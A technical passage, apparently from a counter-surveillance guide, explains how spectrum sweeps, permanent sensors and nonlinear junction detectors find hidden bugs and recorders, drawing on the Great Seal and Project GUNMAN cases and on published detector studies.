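This method is bad at catching short bursts. A transmission that lasts one millisecond appears on the screen only if the filter is passing its frequency at that moment. The chance is about 1 in 240 with the wider filter and 1 in 20,000 with the narrower one. Most analysers have a "max hold" setting that keeps the highest reading at each frequency, which helps if the bursts repeat. If a transmitter sends one burst a second, with timing unrelated to the filter's passes, the wider filter would need a little over nine minutes to have a 90% chance of recording at least one.

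A real-time analyser digitises a whole block of spectrum at once, without gaps, so it can catch a single burst within that block. But the block may be only 100 MHz wide, and a sweep up to 10 GHz covers a hundred such blocks. Unless the operator knows where to look, the analyser monitors each block only about 1% of the time.

Signals spread over a wide band cause a different problem, because they can be hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a bug emits one microwatt at 1 GHz and the antenna is 10 m away. In free space the signal arrives at −82.4 dBm. If it fits inside the 10 kHz filter, it appears as an obvious spike 42 dB above the noise floor. If it is spread evenly over 100 MHz, only a ten-thousandth of its power enters the filter, which makes it 40 dB weaker and leaves it less than 2 dB above the noise. The analyser displays signal and noise added together, so the spike becomes a hump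 about 4 dB high. A wider filter doesn't help, because it raises the noise as much as the signal. Averaging many passes helps, and so does moving closer. At 1 m the signal is 20 dB stronger, which is a good reason to record the spectrum at several places in a large room.

A strong legitimate signal can also hide a weak one next to it. No filter cuts off sharply, and the analyser's own oscillator adds some noise around every strong signal, so a nearby television station appears on the screen with broad shoulders. The operator can reduce the shoulders with a narrower filter, block the station with a notch filter, or turn a directional antenna away from it. Comparing readings from outside and inside also helps. If a station falls by 10 dB indoors and something on its shoulder rises, the two probably have different sources.

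### One burst a day

Even an ideal analyser has to be running when the bug transmits. Suppose a bug stores what it hears and sends it in one short burst a day, at a random time, and a sweep team spends four hours monitoring the spectrum. The chance that the burst falls within the sweep is

$$\frac{4}{24} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The chance of catching the burst is one in six at best, if the team covers every frequency throughout the four hours and recognises the burst. If the analyser covers the right block of frequencies only a tenth of the time, the chance falls to one in sixty.

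The next table extends this to repeated sweeps and compares them with permanent sensors. It assumes that the bug is in place from the start, the first sweep is within 30 days, and each instrument recognises any burst it receives. The scanning sensor spends a tenth of its time on each band, like the single-receiver sensor in the earlier phone example.

| Arrangement | Chance of catching a burst in 30 days | In a year |
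|---|---|---|
| Four-hour sweep every quarter | 17% | 52% |
| Four-hour sweep every month | 17% | 89% |
| Permanent sensor, scanning | 96% | Almost 100% |
| Permanent sensor, all bands at once | 100% | 100% |

Even a mediocre permanent sensor is much more likely to detect a bug that rarely transmits than a monthly sweep by specialists with the best equipment. If the bug transmits only during a ten-hour working day, a four-hour sweep within those hours has a 40% chance of catching a given short transmission, and a sweep at night has no chance.

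The comparison covers only the radio part of the sweep. A ceiling sensor may be too far away to receive a very weak signal, usually has no connection to the mains or telephone wiring, and can't check inside a socket. A hand search can find a bug that isn't transmitting at the time, but there are long gaps between searches. A bug planted at a random time between quarterly sweeps stays in place for six and a half weeks on average, even if the next sweep is certain to find it. An owner with valuable secrets has good reason to pay for both sensors and hand searches.

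### The carving in the ambassador's library

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It contained a microphone. By the early 1950s the carving hung in the library of Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, and several searches found nothing.

According to NSA's *"The Thing" and I*, in the autumn of 1951 an American officer followed up a tip by monitoring the radio spectrum at the embassy and heard a conversation from the ambassador's office. His assistant walked around the office calling out which corner he was in, and the signal soon disappeared. Within weeks, security staff had taken the room apart and found nothing. In the same year, staff passed a metal detector over the carving during a routine check and again found nothing. The State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* says the detector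 failed because the device contained no iron or steel. That explanation fits a magnetic detector better than an ordinary one, which also responds to copper.

Soviet workers renovated Spaso House in early 1952, and further inspections found nothing. The new ambassador, George Kennan, wrote in his memoirs (quoted in Atlas Obscura) that either the Soviets had changed their habits or "our methods of detection were out of date".

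In September the State Department sent Joseph Bezjian, a technical security officer, who suspected that the eavesdroppers removed or silenced their devices whenever a search team arrived. So he moved into Spaso House as a guest, and a colleague brought his equipment in separately. After three days, Kennan began dictating to his secretary in the library, using what the State Department says was an old dispatch that had already been published. Bezjian, listening in the attic, soon heard the ambassador's voice on his receiver. He went down to the library while the dictation continued, followed the signal to the back wall, and had his colleague remove objects one at a time. Within four minutes of entering the room, he had traced the signal to the carving. It disappeared when he knocked the carving with his antenna. He and his colleague spent the night demolishing the wall behind the carving and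 found nothing more.

The device had no battery and no wires. The FBI's technical report of December 1952 describes a silver-plated copper cylinder about 2.5 cm across, with a rod antenna about 23 cm long. A thin metal foil covered one end, with a metal disc behind it. The cylinder resonated at about 1,700 MHz. When someone aimed a radio beam at it, it absorbed part of the energy and sent it out again. Sound moved the foil and changed the resonance, so the outgoing wave carried the conversation. According to NSA's *Cold War* (2021), the beam came from a van parked outside, and the microphone was virtually impossible to detect when the beam was off.

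No radio sweep could have found the device while the van was not transmitting, whatever equipment it used. A nonlinear junction detector (NLJD), had one been available, would have had little to detect because the device contained no semiconductors. Bezjian succeeded because he gave the eavesdroppers a reason to turn on the beam. A modern team that compares the spectrum inside and outside the room could still mistake such a beam for a broadcast station, because the beam also comes from outside and probably gets weaker on its way in.

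The US Naval Research Laboratory then built a detector that didn't depend on the eavesdroppers' radio beam. It combined a radio source covering roughly 65 to 3,000 MHz to energise any resonator in the room, a tone generator to provide sound, and a receiver to pick up the resonator's signal. An eavesdropper could notice the radio source, so a team that wanted to stay undetected had to use only the receiver and rely on the eavesdroppers' beam, as Bezjian had. The laboratory calculated that a one-watt source would work at up to 180 m in open space. In a trial near buildings, with about two watts and a less sensitive receiver, the range was about 30 m. The FBI warned the State Department that even finding more such microphones would not guarantee security, because the resonator was only one of many possible devices. According to the NSA, nobody ever found another microphone of this type.

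### The typewriters of Project GUNMAN

The second case also happened at the Moscow embassy. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's published history, describes how Soviet intelligence put implants into IBM Selectric typewriters there and at the Leningrad consulate. The first arrived in October 1976, and the Americans did not notice them until 1984.

Each implant sat inside a metal bar beneath the keyboard and sensed the movements of the parts that positioned the type ball. It reduced each character to four bits, stored up to eight characters, and sent them to a listening post in a radio burst at around 30, 60 or 90 MHz. At an assumed five keystrokes a second, it would have sent a burst about every 1.6 seconds, but only while someone was typing. A team that swept the office while the typewriters were idle would have had no typed text to intercept.

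Maneki gives several reasons why the sweeps failed:

- Much of the teams' equipment dated from the 1950s, and the bursts ended before the older analysers could register them.
- Soviet operators could switch the implants off by remote control when inspectors were nearby.
- The implants transmitted in the same band as local television stations, so American analysers missed them.
- The designers had filtered out the harmonics that an NLJD looks for.

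Newer analysers, which could add up energy over time, might have found the signal. Maneki writes that even then the team would have needed some luck, because the typewriter and the implant both had to be on while the analyser was tuned to the right range.

The breakthrough came in 1983, when a friendly government (France, according to Crypto Museum) told the Americans about an implant in equipment at its own embassy. The NSA decided to replace as much of the electronic equipment at the U.S. embassy in Moscow as it could and examine the old machines in the United States. Before shipping the replacements, it tested and X-rayed every item and kept the images for later comparison. It brought back about 11 tons of old equipment.

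About 25 people then inspected the returned equipment, X-raying each item and comparing the image with a known standard. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that looked like one solid part to the naked eye. Six of the 44 typewriters in the first lot contained implants, and inspectors later found ten more, seven in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

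An X-ray shows only the parts that someone chooses to image. In 1978 a technician X-rayed typewriters at the embassy and cleared them. He assumed that any modification would involve the power supply, so he imaged only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor. The implants of that period ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. In the same year, inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney and never worked out its purpose.

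The search that succeeded was also far larger than an ordinary sweep. The NSA's inspectors used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid X-ray film, and Maneki reports that the company was then making about 3,000 a year. Few owners could repeat this every quarter. However, owners can take reference X-rays of new equipment before it enters the room, as the NSA did, which makes any later inspection much easier.

### Salamandra and other tests of bug detectors

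Published measurements of how well people find bugs are rare. Valeros and Garcia bought five inexpensive devices, priced from about $9 to $65: three small FM microphones that transmitted between 102 and 114 MHz, a baby monitor at 864 MHz, and a bug that used the 2G mobile network. To find them, they wrote Salamandra, a free program that runs with a USB television receiver. It counts the frequency steps where the power exceeds a threshold, and raises an alarm when the count is high enough. The count rises further close to a transmitter, because a strong signal spills over into neighbouring steps, so the searcher can locate the bug by moving to where the count is highest.

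The researchers chose the thresholds by testing many settings in different places, with and without a bug present. They compared the results with those of the Ghost, a commercial handheld detector. The percentages below come from the counts in the study, because some of the printed rates don't match those counts.

| Detector | Bugs detected | False alarms with no bug |
|---|---|---|
| Salamandra, strict setting | 16 of 42 (38%) | 0 of 37 |
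| Salamandra, medium setting | 22 of 42 (52%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Salamandra, sensitive setting | 25 of 42 (60%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| Ghost | 24 of 39 (62%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |

Valeros and Garcia prefer the strict setting and consider it better than the Ghost. This is hard to accept for a secure room, where missing 26 of 42 bugs is much worse than investigating a few false alarms. Zero false alarms in 37 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a true rate of 8% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. The program may also do worse in a new building, because the researchers chose the settings on the same runs they used to measure performance.

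Two researchers tested Salamandra in real homes. One had ten minutes to hide a bug, and the other then came in and used Salamandra to look for it.

| Trial | Bug | Time to first alarm | Time to find the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F-908 | 3 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 2 | MicroSpy | 7 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 3 | F-908 | 10 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 4 | EAR-1 | 25 minutes | Not found |
| 5 | F-908 | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |

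Detection was quick in most trials, but locating the bug took much longer. The four bugs that the searcher found took an average of 31 minutes to locate, although the study gives averages of 15 and 20 minutes in different places. In the first trial, small movements of the antenna changed the reading so much that the searcher could only narrow the location to two likely places and then look by hand. In the fifth, he knew the bug's position to within 20 cm but still took a long time to see it. The bug in the fourth trial was hard to detect, but interference from nearby cables had disrupted its transmission so badly that the person listening heard none of the ten test passwords.

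All the bugs in the five trials were FM microphones that transmitted continuously, which made them easier to find. The trials did not include the 2G bug, and Valeros and Garcia concede that such devices remain difficult to find. Every trial included a bug, so the trials did not measure how long a searcher would spend in a room without one before giving up.

The receiver covers about 50 to 1,760 MHz, which leaves out Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and many cellular bands. It also receives only a small slice of that range at a time. A sample of its output covers 2.8 MHz, and the full range contains about 610 slices of that width. If the receiver scans all of them every second, it spends at most 1.6 milliseconds on each, so it would miss most isolated short bursts. Owners of secure rooms can use a receiver like this to practise the method or look for a cheap FM bug, but it can't replace a professional analyser.

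Consumer detectors sold since then have much the same weaknesses. Their radio readings shift when the user moves a little, because of other signals in an ordinary room. Many phone apps marketed as bug detectors only read the phone's magnetometer, which responds only to objects within a few centimetres at best.

*I Always Feel Like Somebody's Sensing Me!* (Singh, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) describes SnoopDog, a system that looks for wireless sensors observing the user. The user moves about while the system records nearby encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. A camera streaming compressed video sends more data when the picture changes, so its traffic rises and falls with the user's movement. In the researchers' own tests on several devices, SnoopDog detected this link 95.2% of the time. The method lets a sweep operator identify a camera's encrypted signal without decoding it, but it works only while the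 camera is streaming over Wi-Fi, not when it is saving video to a memory card instead.

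## How does a nonlinear junction detector find electronics that are switched off?

A nonlinear junction detector (NLJD) can find a silent recorder or a bug with a flat battery because the detector supplies the energy. As the operator moves the antenna over a wall or a chair, the detector receives signals at two and three times the frequency it transmits. *Non-linear junction detector*, an American patent from 2000, gives the example of a 900 MHz transmitter, which has harmonics at 1,800 and 2,700 MHz. Plaster, wood and solid metal reflect the signal only at 900 MHz, so a return at the harmonics suggests a semiconductor.

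### How a junction makes harmonics

In a resistor, current is proportional to voltage. A semiconductor junction, the boundary between two differently treated regions of silicon, passes current much more easily in one direction than in the other. For small voltages, engineers describe it with the first few terms of a power series,

$$i = a_1 v + a_2 v^2 + a_3 v^3,$$

where *i* is the current, *v* is the voltage, and the constants depend on the component. For an ideal resistor, *a₂* and *a₃* are zero.

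The detector's signal produces a voltage across the junction, $v = V\cos\omega t$, where *V* is its amplitude and *ω* is 2π times its frequency. Squaring and cubing a cosine produces cosines at higher frequencies:

$$\cos^2\omega t = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\omega t), \qquad \cos^3\omega t = \tfrac{1}{4}(3\cos\omega t + \cos 3\omega t).$$

Substituting these into the series gives

$$i = \frac{a_2V^2}{2} + \left(a_1V + \frac{3a_3V^3}{4}\right)\cos\omega t + \frac{a_2V^2}{2}\cos 2\omega t + \frac{a_3V^3}{4}\cos 3\omega t.$$

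The last two terms are currents at two and three times the original frequency. They flow through the device's wires and circuit traces, which act as small antennas and radiate radio waves at those frequencies.

According to the standard equation for an ideal diode, a 10 mV signal at room temperature produces a second-harmonic current about 10% as large as the current at the original frequency, and a third-harmonic current about 0.6% as large. At 5 mV, these percentages fall to about 5% and 0.16%. A weaker signal therefore reduces the harmonics much more than it reduces an ordinary echo.

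The detector can find a device that has no battery, because the curved relation between current and voltage is a property of the junction itself. However, as Tech Briefs pointed out in March 2018, a working device has a standing voltage across its junctions, which moves them to a different part of the curve. It may therefore return a different signal when it is on than when it is off.

### Why the range is so short

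Suppose the detector transmits a power *P* from a distance *R*. The power that reaches the device is proportional to *P*/*R*². Since the second-harmonic current grows with the square of the voltage, the second-harmonic power grows with the square of the incoming power, which gives *P*²/*R*⁴. The harmonic then spreads out on the way back and loses another factor of *R*². The same reasoning with a cube gives the third harmonic:

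$$P_2 \propto \frac{P^2}{R^6}, \qquad P_3 \propto \frac{P^3}{R^8}.$$

These laws apply to weak signals in the far field. Doubling the distance divides the second-harmonic return by 64. Since that return grows with the square of the transmitted power, restoring it takes √64 = 8 times the power. The third-harmonic return falls by a factor of 256 but grows with the cube of the power, so restoring it takes ∛256, or about 6.3, times the power.

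| Signal | Loss when distance doubles | Power needed to double the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radar echo | 12 dB | 16 times |
| Second harmonic | 18 dB | 8 times |
| Third harmonic | 24 dB | 6.3 times |

The third harmonic appears to have an advantage in the last column, but it usually starts from a much lower level in electronics.

Perez, Mazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the Presence of Electronic Devices in Smart Homes*, give the full equation for the second harmonic:

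$$P_2 = \frac{G_r\,\lambda^2\,(P\,G_t)^2\,\sigma}{(4\pi)^4 R^6}.$$

Here *Gₜ* and *Gᵣ* are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas, and *σ* describes how well the device turns incoming power into the harmonic. In the example below, *λ* is the wavelength of the harmonic, as in a similar equation in Farrukh Aslam's *Wideband harmonic radar detection* (2008). Perez and colleagues use the transmitted wavelength, which would make every result 6 dB stronger.

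Suppose the detector transmits 1 W at 1 GHz, both antennas have 6 dB of gain, and *σ* is 10⁻⁶ m⁴/W, within the range of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ that Perez and colleagues consider typical.

| Distance | Second harmonic at the receiver |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | −54 dBm |
| 1 m | −72 dBm |
| 2 m | −91 dBm |
| 10 m | −132 dBm |

At 10 m, the phone in the earlier example delivered about ten billion times as much power to the receiver, while transmitting only a tenth as much.

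Because the returned signal falls with the sixth power of distance, a device with a *σ* 1,000 times smaller returns 30 dB less but reduces the detector's range only by a factor of about three. An operator can therefore compensate by moving to about a third of the distance.

Real devices don't follow the theory exactly. When Perez and colleagues varied the power sent to a laptop, each extra decibel raised the second harmonic by about 1.45 dB instead of the expected 2 dB. They accept this as a good approximation, but if the exponent of 1.45 held at every distance, doubling the range would take about ten times the power instead of eight. Farrukh Aslam cites a range equation for the third harmonic in which the measured exponent is about 2.5 instead of 3 and varies slightly between targets.

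### Telling a circuit from a rusty nail

A corroded joint can also produce harmonics, because the current through the thin film of oxide between the two pieces of metal isn't proportional to the voltage. Almost every wall has such joints at its nails, screws and bolts.

Corroded joints and diodes produce different harmonics because their currents differ in symmetry. Reversing the voltage across an ideal oxide film reverses the current without changing its size, so *a₂* must be zero, because *v²* is positive whichever way the voltage points. The joint then produces a third harmonic but no second. A diode conducts better in one direction, so it has a large *a₂* and a strong second harmonic. Many detectors display both harmonics for the operator to compare: a stronger second suggests electronics, and a stronger third suggests corroded metal.

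The comparison works less well in practice. A joint between two different metals isn't perfectly symmetrical, so it may return some second harmonic too. Farrukh Aslam also warns that poor isolation between the two receiving channels can make the third harmonic from a semiconductor and the second harmonic from a corroded joint appear fairly strong.

The ratio also changes with distance. Under the range laws, an object that returns equal second and third harmonics at 25 cm returns a second harmonic 6 dB stronger than the third at 50 cm. A rusty joint can therefore look more like electronics from farther away. Raising the power has the opposite effect, because 3 dB more power adds 6 dB to the second harmonic and 9 dB to the third. At high power the junction saturates, and the simple power series no longer predicts either harmonic. An object may also contain both kinds of junction, such as a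 circuit board fixed with an old screw.

*Pulse transmitting non-linear junction detector*, a patent by Barsumian and Jones that belongs to the manufacturer Research Electronics International, describes two further checks. The detector compares the harmonics at several transmitter powers. It also turns them into sound, and according to the patent, a semiconductor gives a clean tone while a joint between metals gives a noisy one. Tapping the wall can make the difference clearer, because a loose joint moves and its reading jumps, while a soldered chip's reading stays steady. If the result is still unclear, someone has to open the wall.

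### Keeping the detector from finding itself

The transmitter's amplifier also contains transistors, so it produces harmonics of its own. If its second harmonic is 30 dB weaker than its 1 W signal, the transmitter emits 1 mW at the frequency the receiver is tuned to. If a nearby wall reflects one ten-thousandth of that back to the receiver, the reflection arrives at −40 dBm. The device in the example returned only −72 dBm at 1 m, so an empty wall would produce a reading more than a thousand times stronger.

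*Back-to-Back Diplexers for Nonlinear Junction Detection* (Mazzaro, Gallagher and colleagues, 2020), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes two ways the transmitter's own harmonics can spoil a search. Reflections of these harmonics cause false alarms, and harmonics that leak straight into the receiver can hide a weak return from a device.

A low-pass filter between the amplifier and the antenna solves this by letting the original frequency through and blocking the harmonics. Mazzaro and colleagues call for it to weaken the harmonics by at least 50 dB. In the example, this reduces the reflection from the wall to −90 dBm, about 18 dB below the return from the device. The receiver needs a high-pass filter that weakens the original signal by at least 70 dB, because that strong signal could otherwise overload it.

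A single filter can't cover the whole range from 300 MHz to 2 GHz, because it would also pass the second harmonic of a 300 MHz signal, at 600 MHz. The laboratory therefore divided the range into five bands, the lowest from 300 to 450 MHz. Its design uses pairs of diplexers, filters that send high and low frequencies to different outputs. An ordinary filter reflects the unwanted harmonic back towards the amplifier, but a diplexer can send it into a resistor that absorbs it.

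When reflections limit detection, better filters help more than a more sensitive receiver. Each time the distance doubles, a wall's reflection falls by at most about 12 dB, while the device's second harmonic falls by 18 dB, so the harmonic gets weaker relative to the reflection as distance increases.

### What hand-held detectors achieve

Tech Briefs puts the usual range for finding hidden electronics at 15–30 cm and the maximum at about 2 m. The four commercial detectors that Farrukh Aslam listed in 2008 transmitted between 850 and 1,005 MHz. Three had listed transmitter powers between 100 mW and 2 W. Under the second-harmonic law, extending the range from 30 cm to 2 m would take almost 300 times the power, so a hand-held detector can't be made to cover a room just by raising its transmitter power.

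Harmonic radar is another name for an NLJD, and researchers often use the term for larger systems. A Turkish research group built a portable one that, according to Microwaves & RF's *Harmonic Radars Search for Hidden Devices* (2016), transmits 32 dBm (about 1.6 W) at 1.95–2.05 GHz and can detect returns as weak as −103 dBm. It detected a 1.85 by 1.85 cm semiconductor target at more than 50 cm. If 50 cm were its maximum range, detecting the same target at 1 m would take about 13 W of transmit power, and at 2 m about 100 W.

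Mazzaro and colleagues describe a similarly weak return from a target farther away. With a 1 W transmitter, the second-harmonic return at 3 m is typically below −80 dBm, or less than ten trillionths of a watt. Their report is about filters, and they didn't test how often a searcher would find a hidden device.

The home-electronics study by Perez and colleagues is more useful for judging ordinary objects. They used commercial radio components in an occupied flat, transmitting at 2.35 GHz and listening at 4.7 GHz. They unplugged every device and removed its batteries. In one test they fed the signal into the object through a wire, and in the other they placed the object about 35 cm from two antennas and compared the readings with and without it. The table shows how far each reading rose above the background. They counted a rise of 5 dB as a detection in the wired test and 3 dB over the air.

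| Object | By wire | Over the air |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 7.1 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Laptop | 14.1 dB | 12.2 dB |
| Remote control | 1.6 dB | 8.7 dB |
| Light control | 10.2 dB | 3.8 dB |
| Buzzer | 9.0 dB | 2.7 dB |
| Loudspeaker | 12.6 dB | 0.4 dB |
| Fan | 12.7 dB | 0.2 dB |
| Rusty screw | 6.4 dB | 0.0 dB |
| Clean screw | 2.6 dB | 0.4 dB |

The radar also detected a smart plug, a smart light bulb, a home hub, an arrival sensor and a wireless button over the air, bringing the total to nine different devices. It missed the buzzer, the fan and the loudspeaker, though a plain loudspeaker contains no semiconductors for it to detect.

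The two columns differ so much because a semiconductor is hard to detect unless the signal can get in and out. The remote control barely registered through the wire but gave a clear reading over the air, so its own wiring and circuit board evidently carried the signal better than the researchers' connection did. A memory chip may contain billions of junctions, but only those that receive enough of the signal contribute much to the harmonic, so the number of transistors is a poor guide to the strength of the return.

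The rusty screw exceeded the threshold when tested by wire but not over the air. This is encouraging, but one screw in one position is weak evidence about a wall containing many. The study used only the second harmonic, so the usual comparison with the third was not possible.

The researchers chose the 3 dB threshold by hand after considering which objects ought to register. A common rule of thumb of 8 dB would have left only four confident detections: the calculator, the laptop, the smart plug and the remote control. The researchers also tested too few objects without electronics to establish a false alarm rate for an ordinary room.

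Its distance measurements don't test the range law. The laptop's return was strongest at 35 cm, not at the shortest distance of 15 cm. All the measurements were within ten wavelengths of the antennas, where waves from different parts of an antenna can reinforce or cancel each other. Perez and colleagues suggest that the technology might eventually cover a whole house. A follow-up study, *Evaluating the practical range of harmonic radar to detect smart electronics* (Perez, Arguello and colleagues, 2023), found that a prototype could reliably detect some devices at about 2 m. That range would be useful for searching furniture but is less than the width of most meeting rooms.

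### Longer-range research radars

Research systems detect devices from farther away by using larger antennas, more complicated signals and more computation. *Fully Digital Phased Array Harmonic Radar for Detecting Concealed Electronic Devices* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with 64 transmitting and receiving channels. It transmits at 3–3.2 GHz and receives at 6–6.4 GHz. It steers a narrow beam by adjusting the phase of each channel instead of moving the antennas.

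Concentrating the transmitted signal into a beam is especially useful for detecting harmonics, because delivering ten times as much power to the device produces 100 times as much power at the second harmonic. Using a beam to receive the harmonic strengthens the signal further.

The system measures distance as well as direction. Its range resolution, the smallest separation at which it can distinguish two objects by distance alone, follows from the 400 MHz width of the received band:

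$$\frac{c}{2B} = \frac{3\times10^8}{2\times 4\times10^8} = 0.375\ \text{m},$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth. The average error in measured distance was 32.3 cm, and in open space the error in angle was below one degree. At 10 m, one degree corresponds to about 17 cm, so the system could direct a searcher to the right part of a desk or shelf.

Hackaday reported in February 2026 that the radar had detected unpowered cameras, a drone, a walkie-talkie and several other devices at up to about 10 m. Putting the devices in a desk drawer increased the distance error by only about 10%. With several devices present, the distance error reached about 0.7 m at worst. These results are impressive, but the researchers knew where the targets were, and a room full of permitted electronics and corroded joints would be a harder test. Large reflecting surfaces might also cause trouble,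 because the transmitter suppresses its own harmonics by only 28.8 dB, well below the 50 dB of filtering that Mazzaro and colleagues recommend.

Tech Briefs describes another research design, which adds a code to the transmitted signal and searches the second harmonic for the same code. Matching a long code averages out much of the noise, and the delay gives the distance. The code has to allow for the junction's squaring of the signal, which doubles its phase as well as its frequency. A shift of 180 degrees becomes 360 degrees and disappears, but a shift of 90 degrees becomes 180 degrees, which is easy to recognise.

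The article claims a range of 100 m on the ground but does not specify the target or the transmitter power. Extending a detector's range from 2 m to 100 m requires an improvement of about 102 dB. Increasing the transmitter power by a factor of 100 would contribute 40 dB. Adding 10 dB of gain to each antenna would contribute another 30 dB, because the transmitting antenna's gain counts twice. The code would still have to supply about 32 dB. This is possible in principle, but the equipment would be nothing like an ordinary hand-held detector.

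Much longer ranges usually involve very different targets, so they are a poor guide to finding a voice recorder inside a chair. Farrukh Aslam describes METRRA, a US Army system from the late 1970s for finding tanks and other vehicles behind foliage. It used the third harmonic from metal contacts, the same effect that causes false alarms indoors, and reportedly worked at 1 km. *SFCW harmonic radar system for maritime search and rescue* reports a range of 5,800 m over the Baltic Sea with a 100 W transmitter, but its targets were powered tags that the researchers had designed to return a harmonic.

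### Walls, cases and small circuits

Anything between the detector and the device weakens the signal in both directions, and each decibel lost on the way in weakens the second harmonic by two. If a partition absorbs 3 dB each way, the harmonic at the receiver falls by 6 + 3 = 9 dB, which shortens the range by almost 30%. A metal case that blocks 10 dB each way weakens the harmonic by 30 dB and reduces the range to about a third. Thick metal with no openings can make the harmonic undetectable, so the team has to open or X-ray such objects.

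Small circuits, such as those in tiny recorders and memory cards, are among the hardest to detect because they make poor antennas. A good length for a simple antenna is half a wavelength, which is about 17 cm at 900 MHz. A circuit 2 cm across picks up relatively little of the signal at that frequency and radiates the harmonics poorly. At 3 GHz, half a wavelength is only 5 cm, which suits small circuits better, but many walls absorb more of the signal at higher frequencies.

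A device's own filters also affect detection. Farrukh Aslam explains that a detector working within a phone's operating band should find the phone from farther away, because the phone's filters let the signal in. But when Perez and colleagues tested a laptop, they expected a strong return around the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band, found a pronounced dip near 2.45 GHz, and chose 2.35 GHz instead. A detector that can use several frequencies therefore has a better chance of finding an unknown device than one fixed at a single frequency.

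A linearly polarised antenna produces waves whose electric field points along a fixed line, and it may miss a circuit whose wiring is at right angles to that line, so the operator has to scan each surface twice, turning the antenna between passes. A circularly polarised antenna needs only one pass because its field rotates. At certain distances, the waves can also cancel at the device and leave a gap in coverage, but moving the antenna during the search usually fills it.

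### Time, permitted equipment and interference

A search at close range takes time. An empty room measuring 6 by 5 m with a 2.7 m ceiling has about 120 square metres of wall, floor and ceiling. If the antenna covers a strip 20 cm wide and the operator moves it at 10 cm a second, one pass takes about 100 minutes without stops. Two passes with a linearly polarised antenna take well over three hours. Furniture adds surfaces to scan, and every alarm interrupts the search.

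A permitted conference telephone on the table can easily return a stronger second harmonic than a small device in the wall behind it, and both show the same pattern of a strong second and weak third harmonic. The team should therefore remove as much equipment as it can before scanning. Smoke detectors, thermostats and electronic light switches usually have to stay, so the team needs to check them by hand or compare them with identical units. Useful readings are even harder to get near live server racks.

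Software may eventually help distinguish known devices from new ones. Kotz and other researchers at Dartmouth College have developed ICED, a harmonic-radar system intended to identify devices from a known set and detect devices it has not measured before. To work in a secure room, it would also have to detect an unfamiliar device beside a familiar one, when the receiver picks up harmonics from both at once.

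Other transmitters can cause misleading readings. One of the commercial detectors on Farrukh Aslam's list transmits at 888.5 MHz, so its harmonics are at 1,777 and 2,665.5 MHz. In Europe, phones transmit around the first frequency and cell towers around the second, so a harmonic reading may come from a phone in the next room. Before transmitting, the detector that Barsumian and Jones describe measures the background at possible harmonic frequencies and selects a quiet channel. An operator can also turn off the transmitter after an alarm. If the reading remains, it comes from another source.

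### Limits on the transmitter

Because an NLJD transmits, rules limit the frequency and power it can use, even if other settings would improve the search. These rules vary by country, and a detector that is legal in one may interfere with phone networks in another. Barsumian and Jones therefore allow for changing the operating frequency to suit the country.

American rules limit a detector's average power, but a detector can get more range from the same average power by transmitting in short pulses. If it transmits for a tenth of the time at ten times the power, the second harmonic is 100 times stronger during each pulse, and ten times stronger on average, than with a continuous signal of the same average power. Under the range law, this extends the range by almost 50%. The improvement ends when the pulse is strong enough to saturate the junction.

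Human exposure sets another limit. The commercial detector at 888.5 MHz has a listed effective radiated power of 40 dBm, so in its main direction the signal is as strong as that from a 10 W transmitter whose antenna favours no direction. At a distance *r*, the simple far-field estimate is

$$S = \frac{10}{4\pi r^2},$$

where *S* is the power per square metre. This gives 0.8 W/m² at 1 m and about 20 W/m² at 20 cm. International guidelines set a reference level of about 4.4 W/m² for the public at this frequency, averaged over the whole body and 30 minutes. A continuous beam would reach that level at about 42 cm. A brief pass gives a much lower average, and an extension pole keeps the antenna away from the operator. People in the next room may be closer to it, with only a thin partition between them and the beam, so the team should clear the other side before spending a long time on one part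 of the wall.

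## Why are recorders and storage media that never transmit so hard to find?

A non-transmitting recorder saves sound or pictures to its own memory, so it sends no signal for permanent sensors or a sweep team to detect, however long they monitor the spectrum. Its microphone responds to sound but emits nothing. Most recorders also run on batteries, so they leave no trace on the mains wiring.

A running recorder still produces unintended emissions, and researchers have built several systems to detect them. A recorder without power, or a memory card in a drawer, produces none, so a searcher has to rely on a nonlinear junction detector (NLJD), X-rays, a hand search and, in some police work, dogs.

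### What a running recorder leaks

The microphone's small voltage passes through an amplifier to an analog-to-digital converter (ADC), which measures it thousands of times a second and turns each measurement into a number. A processor then compresses the numbers and stores them. In a typical voice recorder, one chip contains both the ADC and the processor. The system clock and a separate, usually slower clock for the ADC both matter here.

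Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *DeHiREC*, measured what these clocks leak. They bought 13 voice recorders, chosen mainly by sales on a large shopping site, and held a near-field probe 3 cm from each, after removing any metal shell. All 13 emitted signals between about 20 and 150 MHz, in rows of evenly spaced peaks. On standby, the peaks from one model, the Sogou C1, were 26.0 MHz apart, which matches its system clock. When it started recording, extra peaks appeared about 3.23 MHz apart, close to its ADC clock frequency of 3.25 MHz. The two clock signals mix inside the chip, so the peaks appear at

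$$f = k f_{\text{clk}} \pm l f_{\text{ADC}},$$

where *k* is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and *l* can also be zero. For the Sogou C1, this puts peaks at 26 MHz, at 22.75 and 29.25 MHz, and so on.

The extra peaks show whether a recorder is recording or merely on. When the researchers cut the wire between the microphone and the chip in one recorder, the emissions became much weaker. The current in the ADC depends on the microphone's signal, so anything that changes that signal also changes the emissions.

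### Confirming that the source is a recorder

Evenly spaced peaks aren't enough to identify a recorder, because loudspeakers and earphones contain similar chips. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a way to change the current in the ADC from a distance and see whether the emissions changed with it.

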